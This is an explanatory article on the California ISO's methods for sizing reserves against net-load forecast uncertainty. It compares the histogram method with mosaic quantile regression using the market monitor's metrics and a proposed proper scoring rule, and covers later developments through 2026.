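Until February 2023, CAISO used the histogram method, which takes the two quantiles from past errors at the same hour of day. This method ignores the current weather forecast, so it amounts to a climatology of errors. Its replacement, mosaic quantile regression, relates the extreme errors in load, wind and solar to the current forecast of each. It then combines the three results into a single variable to predict the quantile of the net-load error. In principle, this should work better because solar output is hardest to predict on partly cloudy days, when the forecast is neither very low nor very high.

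CAISO and its market monitor, an independent department, compare the methods by four measures:

- coverage, the share of errors within the requirement;
- requirement, the average reserve that the method asks for;
- closeness, the average distance between the error and the requirement;
- exceedance, the average amount by which the error exceeds the requirement when it does.

In CAISO's *Review of mosaic quantile regression for estimating net load uncertainty* (2023), the monitor applied both methods to February to September 2023, giving each the same 180 days of past data. These results are for the 15-minute market, in MW except for coverage. Evening means 4 to 9 p.m.

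| Hours and direction | Method | Coverage | Requirement | Closeness | Exceedance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hours, upward | Histogram | 97% | 1,510 | 1,464 | 310 |
| | Regression | 96% | 1,367 | 1,337 | 320 |
| All hours, downward | Histogram | 97% | 1,363 | 1,518 | 456 |
| | Regression | 96% | 1,243 | 1,414 | 465 |
| Evening, upward | Histogram | 96% | 1,801 | 1,632 | 375 |
| | Regression | 95% | 1,765 | 1,604 | 424 |
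| Evening, downward | Histogram | 98% | 1,352 | 1,655 | 319 |
| | Regression | 97% | 1,308 | 1,630 | 382 |

The monitor found the histogram slightly more reliable and the regression slightly more economical, but neither was clearly better. It suggested that CAISO consider returning to the histogram while developing a better method, because the histogram covered about as much uncertainty as the regression and gave market participants more predictable requirements.

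The monitor also found that the regression was fitted to very little data. For a weekend hour, the estimate of the 97.5% quantile depended on about five extreme observations out of 205. Without CAISO's caps, some requirements would have been absurd, ranging from −870,000 to 400,000 MW.

*Mosaic Design Performance and Conceptual Framework* (Harvey, 2023), a presentation by a member of CAISO's Market Surveillance Committee, describes the upward results as a trade-off. Over all hours, the regression reduced the requirement by nearly 10%, but coverage fell by one percentage point and misses were 3.2% larger. In the evening, it reduced the requirement by only 2%, while coverage again fell by one point and misses were 13% larger. Harvey suspected that the 180-day record was partly responsible. For 7 p.m. in mid-June, the record reaches back to December, when there is no sun at that hour, so a difference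 between seasons may appear in the regression as an effect of the forecast.

### What a proper score adds to the four measures

Two of the four measures can mislead on their own. Closeness is an average absolute error, which is lowest when the requirement equals the median error, usually near zero, so it tends to favour the method that requires less reserve. Exceedance, the average size of a miss, can get worse when the requirement becomes safer. If two misses are 10 and 100 MW, adding 20 MW of reserve removes the first and reduces the second to 80 MW. The average miss rises from 55 to 80 MW even though the total shortage falls.

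A proper score combines the useful parts. For either end of the interval,

score = requirement + 40 × share of misses × exceedance

The 40 is the 2/α of the interval score for a 95% interval, and also the cost ratio that justifies the 97.5% quantile. Apart from an amount that is the same for both methods, this score is 40 times the pinball loss. Applied to the monitor's figures, it gives:

| Hours and direction | Histogram | Regression |
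|---|---|---|
| All hours, upward | 1,882 | 1,879 |
| All hours, downward | 1,910 | 1,987 |
| Evening, upward | 2,401 | 2,613 |
| Evening, downward | 1,607 | 1,766 |

The monitor rounded coverage to whole percentages, which is enough to explain the differences over all hours, so the methods nearly tie overall on the proper score, as the monitor concluded. Rounding isn't enough to explain the results in the evening, when solar output is falling and the histogram scores 8% better upward and 9% better downward. Those results could still be due to chance, because five evening hours a day over eight months contain only about 200 upward misses for each method, many of them in clusters. To rule out chance, the monitor would have to test the differences between the methods' scores, for example with a block bootstrap.

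The same formula weakens CAISO's original case for the regression. CAISO's *Flexible Ramping Product Refinements Initiative Appendix C* (2020) simulated both methods for six areas throughout 2019 and concluded that the regression was better in all six. The regression lowered the average requirement and exceedance in every area, but it also lowered coverage by 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points. The proper score improves by 10% for PacifiCorp West, 6% for Idaho Power, 4% for California and 1% for NV Energy. It gets slightly worse for PacifiCorp East and about 1% worse for Arizona Public Service.

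### The operator's response

CAISO kept the regression. In *Briefing on mosaic quantile regression analysis*, Motley (2024) told CAISO's governing bodies that the method captured uncertainty better and reduced costs by lowering the average requirement. Motley acknowledged that coverage was slightly below 95% and worse at weekends. CAISO planned to address this by no longer treating weekdays and weekends separately and by using data from the same season of the previous year.

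Part of Motley's evidence was a comparison of the two methods only at what the briefing calls critical times, the intervals when the error exceeded at least one method's reserve requirement. These include every shortage but leave out the reserve each method held when neither fell short. A method that always required more reserve would look better on this measure, so the comparison cannot show which method better balances cost and protection.

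In 2025, CAISO used a single number, the "Hscore", to choose settings for a new day-ahead reserve. The Hscore is the equally weighted average of 84 standardised values for coverage, requirement and exceedance, across seven areas, two directions and two periods of the day (Steckel, 2025, *Imbalance Reserves (IR) Mosaic Parameter Results and Summary*). Steckel lists pinball loss only as a measure that could be added.

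Like the coverage width-based criterion, the Hscore requires a choice of how to weight coverage against width, and equal weights are arbitrary. If the standardisation uses the spread of values among the candidates, adding a poor candidate could change the ranking of the others. The proper score avoids both problems because the quantile level determines its weight on misses.

### The position in 2025 and 2026

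The trade-off was much the same in 2025. The regression's upward requirement in the 15-minute market averaged 1,729 MW, compared with 1,907 MW for the histogram, according to CAISO's *2025 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026). Coverage was 96.7% for the regression and 97.4% for the histogram, against a target of 97.5%. The regression's downward requirement was 1,263 MW with 96.7% coverage, compared with 1,399 MW and 97.6% for the histogram.

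This comparison leaves out exceedance, so we can't tell from it which method is better. If the histogram's upward misses again averaged 310 MW, the regression would score better as long as its own averaged less than about 380 MW.

The saving in reserve may also be worth little. Payments for reserve against uncertainty were $4.1 million in 2025, and the upward price was above zero in at least one area of the main group in only 0.4% of 15-minute intervals. When the price is zero, asking for 178 MW less saves nothing. To estimate the value of the regression, an evaluator would have to look at the few intervals when reserve was scarce, using only information available beforehand to identify them.

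CAISO also uses the regression to test whether each area has enough flexible capacity of its own. In that test, the regression's intervals contained only 88 to 92% of errors in 2025, against a target of 95%. The histogram's contained slightly more, 90 to 94%. Both fall short because they are based on errors that arise over 45 to 55 minutes, while the test covers up to 102.5 minutes ahead. Coverage is lowest for the last quarter of each hour, where this mismatch is greatest. Training either method on errors at the right lead times might fix the problem, but returning to the histogram would not.

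The same quantile can also suit one use and be too strict for another. CAISO's *Western Energy Imbalance Market Resource Sufficiency Evaluation Metrics Report covering Q4 2025* (2026) explains that the market can buy less reserve than the upper quantile when the reserve would cost more than the shortage it is expected to prevent. In the resource sufficiency test, however, an area must show the full amount or face a limit on extra imports, so the monitor has asked CAISO to consider whether 95% is the right level for the test.

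In 2025, operators could add a reserve margin to the day-ahead plan, set at a percentile of the predicted error. CAISO estimates that they used the 97.5th percentile on 4% of days, the 75th on 11% and the 50th on 33%, and added nothing on the other 52%. The 50th percentile covered about 80% of errors rather than 50%, mainly because the model predicted the largest error in each hour while the monitor counted every 15-minute error.

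CAISO had planned to set its day-ahead reserve at the 97.5th percentile, but chose the 90th when the product started in May 2026. The monitor had argued that the higher level would be excessive in many hours, and it still wants CAISO to be ready to lower the level further. By the rule for reserves, the 90% quantile is right if a shortage costs 10 times as much as reserve, and the 97.5% quantile is right if it costs 40 times as much. The true ratio may well be lower a day ahead, because operators can still find more capacity before the power is needed. The proper score for the new requirement would multiply misses by 10, so the method that is best at 97.5% may not be best at 90%.
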